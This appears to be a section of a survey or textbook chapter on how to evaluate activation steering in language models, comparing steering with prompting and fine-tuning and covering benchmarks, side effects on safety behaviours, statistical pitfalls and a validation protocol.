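*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts in two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from a public list of labels for features inside these models, and many are closer to a topic or a type of word than to a trait such as honesty. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that express it. The negative examples were 72 ordinary responses the Gemma model gave to other instructions.

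Each method then had to bring the concept into the model's answers to ten everyday instructions. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a 0 on any of the three gives a score of 0. A vector that makes the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly therefore scores 0. For methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers tried 14 strengths, used five of the instructions to choose the best one for each concept, and reported the score on the other five.

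They also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in new text. The table gives averages over two layers in each model.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, fine-tuning that trains a small edit to the activations | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA, fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 | – |
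| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

Prompting was the best steering method, and its lead was greater on the larger model. It scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while the mean difference scored between 0.16 and 0.32 on both. Detection and steering performance again differed widely for the linear probe, which was among the best detectors but among the worst steering methods.

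The classifier in the last row, which only counts words, did nearly as well as the mean difference without using the model's internals. Wu and colleagues explain that it exploits regularities in text written by language models. An AUROC of 0.94 on this test is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the model's representation of a concept.

The steering test may have put the mean difference at a disadvantage, because its positive and negative examples had different writers and answered different instructions, which introduces a bias that all the examples share. But *Does Steering Break Your Model?* used 72 matched pairs per concept, in which both responses answered the same instruction, and the mean difference still did badly. On Gemma 2 2B, it raised the concept rating by 0.31 and lowered fluency by 0.26, compared with 0.96 and 0.01 for a prompt.

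### A rebuttal for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. For an activation x, the network computes

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

where each d_j is one of the dictionary's directions, z_j is how active that feature is, and b is a fixed vector. Training rewards the network for reproducing x closely while keeping almost every z_j at zero. Each direction can then serve as a steering vector.

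Training uses no labels, so each feature has to be interpreted afterwards. Usually a language model generates a description from texts on which the feature is active. If the description is wrong, steering with that feature won't produce the described concept, even if the feature has a strong and consistent effect.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that bad labels explain much of the low score on AxBench. They labelled the features of Gemma 2 9B using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. For example, they tagged a feature "baseball" if it was active mostly on posts with that tag. They dropped tags that had too few posts, dropped features that hardly affected the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. With tags from several of the forums, the chosen features steered about as well as LoRA had in the original study. Removing the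 check for effect on output made only a modest difference, so most of the gain came from the rest of the procedure.

The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, so it can't be compared directly with scores on the new tags. The new tags seem to be easier targets, since prompting also scored higher on them than on the old labels. Prompting still outscored the autoencoder overall. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose features first and then took whichever tags fitted them. Their result shows that some features steer well towards the right label, but someone who needs a particular concept may still find no good feature for it.

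Another part of Jørgensen and Hansen's explanation is doubtful. They chose a steering strength for each feature and say that the original study used one strength for all of them, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for every concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did use more instructions to choose each strength, which would make the choice less noisy.

### Steering that imitates a prompt

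Since prompts work so well, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, examined what a prompt does to the activations. When an instruction asks for sycophancy, the activations change a great deal at some tokens of the reply and hardly at all at others. An ordinary steering vector pushes every token equally. Their method lets the activation a at each token set the size of the push:

$$a' = a + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w\cdot a + b)\,z$$

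Here z is the steering direction and α is an overall strength. Training adjusts w, b and z so that the steered activations match those under a successful prompt. The strongest version does this at every layer.

The table gives AxBench scores for the concepts from layer 20. HyperSteer is a separate network that produces a new vector for each request.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
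| Mean difference | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| One fixed vector trained to imitate the prompt | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Imitation at every layer, adjusted at each token | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |

Two of these methods beat the prompt. On the larger model, the fixed vector scored almost three times as high as the mean difference. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that a single trained vector can do much better than a mean difference.

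Heyman and Vandeputte found that, at equal coherence, the imitation method also beat prompting at giving three models a persona. It scored 83.9 out of 100 against 71.6 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and led by about one point in the other two. It did not consistently beat prompting on formatting instructions. Gemma 2 9B, for example, followed 71.9% of them with the best steering method, 85.7% with a prompt, and 93.1% with both, so adding steering to a prompt can help even when steering alone does worse than the prompt.

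Imitation needs successful examples to learn from, so it helps little where no prompt works. On the 2B model, its higher AxBench score came with noticeably less relevant answers. AxBench counts that loss, but not changes in the model's knowledge, honesty or other behaviours.

### Side effects on other safety behaviours

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) is the widest study of such changes in safety behaviour. It applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to change refusal, hallucination or bias. It then measured the effects on 18 datasets, which also cover reasoning, truthfulness, moral judgment, political views and social behaviours such as sycophancy.

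They score the intended effect as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. If a model's score rises from 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1, steering has closed half of the gap. Their measure of side effects, called entanglement, is

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N}\left(y'_d - y_d\right)^2}$$

where y_d and y′_d are the scores before and after steering on each of N datasets outside the target. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling. Changes of 0.10, −0.10, 0 and 0 have an average of zero but an entanglement of 0.07. The measure can still hide a disaster, because a drop of 0.8 on one dataset out of 16 gives only 0.2 if the other scores don't move. The worst single change belongs in the results too.

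Social behaviours declined most, with losses of up to 76%. Reasoning hardly changed, with an average entanglement below 2% for every target. A researcher who checked for damage only with an exam such as MMLU could therefore have concluded that steering was harmless.

The side effects also differed between models. Steering against hallucination made Gemma agree with more left-leaning statements and Llama with more right-leaning ones. The largest political shifts were 28% to the left and 25% to the right. Weakening refusal had widespread side effects, but their size varied greatly from model to model.

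Two vectors for the same target can also have different side effects, which a test of the target alone would miss. Siu and colleagues reduced unsupported claims in Llama with vectors from both contrastive activation addition and principal component analysis. The principal component vector also made the model less likely to contradict the text it had been given, while the contrastive activation addition vector made it more likely to.

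The researchers limited side effects by discarding any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without this filter, steering had larger intended effects on refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. Applying the vector only to prompts that resembled the target also usually reduced side effects. This worked badly for bias because prompts about bias looked too much like ordinary ones, so the vector was applied when it should not have been.

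### Are side effects specific to the vector?

Siu and colleagues compare the steered model with the unsteered one, so some of the drift could come from any push of that size, whatever its direction. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) checked this with random directions in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They extracted mean-difference vectors for 67 behaviours in each of three models. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were extracted for. They steered with each of these vectors at five strengths, and another language model scored the replies for all 67 behaviours.

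Steering one behaviour significantly changed between a third and a half of the others. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4, while random directions moved the scores by about 0.007. Most side effects were therefore specific to the vectors. About 64% of the variance followed a single pattern, in which the model became more elaborate or more terse. For example, a vector for initiative may also make explanations longer.

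Researchers cannot rule out side effects by checking that two vectors point in different directions. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in Ong and colleagues' results, and the best related measure 23%. Any such measure predicts the same effect of A on B as of B on A, but in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both effects were significant, the effects had opposite signs. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

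A forecast that Ong and colleagues made from unsteered text did better. They learned how activations at the steered layer relate to those a few layers later, and trained a probe for each behaviour at the later layer. For the effects it predicted to be largest, their method got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. This is useful for deciding what to test first, but the method is wrong too often to replace the test.

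### Comparing methods by their whole effect

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* includes prompting baselines and a random control, and measures a broad set of side effects. Its 15 measures cover the target concept, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, bias, truthfulness and safety, as well as transfer to other languages and dependence on the training data. It plots how the side effects grow as the target effect grows, instead of comparing methods at one strength.

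Heyman and Vandeputte's imitation method raised the concept rating by 1.31 on 50 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, while a prompt raised it by 0.96. But the method also lowered the relevance of the answers by 0.48, while the prompt lowered it by 0.11. The study concluded that no activation method beat a prompt overall, but this depends on how much weight each kind of harm gets, and the main comparison weights eleven measures equally. Someone who needs a stronger effect than a prompt can produce may reasonably accept less relevant answers.

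The mean difference had the same effect on the target concept, 0.31, for prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as for prompts in English. But its damage to relevance rose from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and its damage to fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58. A study that measured only the concept would have reported perfect transfer. When relevance and fluency were also counted, the mean difference kept 46% of its overall gain, while prompting kept all of it.

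*Does Steering Break Your Model?* reports that weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target. Reversing the vector removed these gains or turned them into losses, so they were not a general benefit of small disturbances. An unexpected improvement is still a side effect, and it may not appear in another model.

### Settings fixed before the test

Trying many settings and reporting the best one makes steering look better than it is. Suppose 14 strengths have no effect, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of the 14 will appear to have an effect of 0.17 on average. Measurements on the same questions have related errors, which makes the inflation smaller, but only new questions can remove it. For this reason, AxBench used separate instructions for choosing settings and for scoring. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* chose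 one strength per method on the same English prompts it used to score the methods, and acknowledges that this may inflate their scores.

Even when the tuning and test questions are separate, retuning the steering strength for every new condition is unrealistic, because an operator can't choose a new strength each time a user rewrites a request. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, therefore chose one strength for each method on held-out questions and kept it for all later tests. When several strengths did about equally well, they preferred one where nearby strengths also worked, since an isolated peak may be due to chance. They tested four methods on multiple-choice questions about eight behaviours, using six models from before 2025.

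A method has to pass three gates at the chosen strength:

1. On ordinary prompts, it must reach a high enough score, improve on the unsteered model and give stable results.
2. It must not lower the model's accuracy too much on standard tests of reading, knowledge and language.
3. It must keep its effect when the prompt changes. The changes include an added role, a different template, a translation and text encoded in Base64, a scheme that turns text into strings of letters and digits.

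This changed the conclusions about methods that had looked successful. Contrastive activation addition raised the probability of the target answer on the hallucination questions from 0.59 to 0.78 in Llama 2 7B Chat. At the same strength, the probability fell to 0.72 with a different template, 0.67 with an added role and 0.49 with Base64. A summary for a single behaviour covered two methods on four models. All eight combinations failed the first gate, four passed the second and one passed the third. The results don't show how much adjusting the strength for each changed prompt would have improved performance.

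The third gate is flawed, however, because it measures retention by dividing the probability of the target answer under the changed prompt by the probability under the ordinary one. With two options, a model that cannot read the encoded text will give each a probability of about 0.5, whatever the vector does. In the example above, retention is 63% (0.49 divided by 0.78) even though the effect has vanished. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the vector had raised the probability only from 0.46 to 0.52 under the ordinary prompt. The encoded prompt gave 0.51, so retention was 98%.

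The measure therefore favours vectors that had little effect to begin with. The one combination that passed the gate also fell to about chance level, and it passed because it started from the lowest score. Comparing the steered and unsteered models on the same changed prompts would solve this problem and also show whether the model could read the prompts.

### What counts as one observation

A study can use thousands of questions and still provide little evidence about steering in general. Suppose a researcher tests a method on four models, with 500 prompts each, and finds average effects of 1.8, 1.5, 0.2 and −0.1, for an overall average of 0.85.

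If effects on single prompts have a standard deviation of 2 within each model, treating all 2,000 prompts as independent observations gives a 95% interval of 0.76 to 0.94. This interval is too narrow for a claim about models, because there are only four of them. Their effects have a standard deviation of 0.94, so the standard error of the average is 0.94/√4, or 0.47. With four observations, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on each side of the average, from about −0.65 to 2.35. The data are compatible with no average effect across models of this kind.

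More prompts would barely help. With k models, n prompts per model, a variance of τ² between models and σ² between prompts, the squared standard error of the average is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{kn}$$

Increasing n shrinks only the second term, which in this example is already about a hundred times smaller than the first. With eight models and the same average and spread, the interval would be 0.06 to 1.64, just above zero.

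With 500 prompts per model, the effects of steering in the first two models are clear despite the wide interval, so someone who uses only one of these models can rely on its result. A paper should print every model's result next to the average, because knowing that the effect was large in two models and close to zero in two is more useful here than knowing only the average of 0.85.

The interval also assumes that the models are roughly a random sample. Models from one family are not fully independent, because they usually share much of their design and training data. Siu and colleagues found that the ranking of steering methods was stable across three sizes of Qwen 2.5, but this is weaker evidence than the same result across three models from different companies would be.

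The same reasoning applies within a single model, where the right unit depends on the claim.

| Claim | What the study needs several of |
|---|---|
| This vector works on new questions | Questions |
| This recipe produces a working vector | Extraction runs |
| The method works for behaviours of this kind | Behaviours |
| The method works across models | Models, preferably from different families |

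Ong and colleagues generated 20 replies to each of up to 96 prompts. They correctly reduced each prompt's 20 replies to a single slope before testing, so their tests had at most 96 observations rather than 1,920. The tests support claims about particular vectors in each of the three models, but they don't show that the same side effects would appear in a fourth model or with a vector from a new extraction run.

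Testing many effects at once creates another problem. With 52 vectors and 66 possible side effects for each, there are 3,432 tests. If no side effects existed, a 5% threshold would still flag about 172 of them. Ong and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05\,\frac{k}{m}$$

It accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value, so on average no more than about 5% of the accepted findings should be false. The researchers also split the prompts into two halves and measured everything again in each. The side effects in the two halves had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. Because a judge's scoring biases can be mistaken for properties of the steered model, they also used a second judge from another model family. Its scores correlated at 0.93 with those of the first.

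### A combined protocol

The steps below start with the explanations that take the least computing to rule out and end with those that take the most. A failure at an early step often makes the later ones unnecessary. None of the benchmarks in this section covers the whole list. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* comes close, but it tests only two models, both versions of Gemma 2.

| Alternative explanation | Step that tests it |
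|---|---|
| 1. The researcher picked the setting that happened to look best | Choose the layer, strength, judge and criterion for success on separate data, and fix them before the test |
| 2. The vector depends on the particular examples | Extract it again from new pairs, usually a hundred or more, and with different wording |
| 3. Any push of that size would do the same | Compare it with many null directions that disturb the model equally |
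| 4. The vector only promotes a word or an answer label | Apply it to questions where that answer is wrong, and compare it with a plain logit bias |
| 5. The average hides inputs that move the wrong way | Report the effect on each input and the share with a reversed effect |
| 6. The effect exists only in the test format | Test open-ended text like that in the intended use, along with the other requirements of Pres and colleagues, and change the prompts without retuning |
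| 7. A prompt or fine-tuning would work as well | Tune these baselines with equal care, and compare the methods at equal levels of harm |
| 8. The target improved because something else broke | Measure abilities, safety and social behaviours, and report the worst change as well as the average |
| 9. The result belongs to one model | Repeat the whole procedure in several families, and calculate the uncertainty across models |
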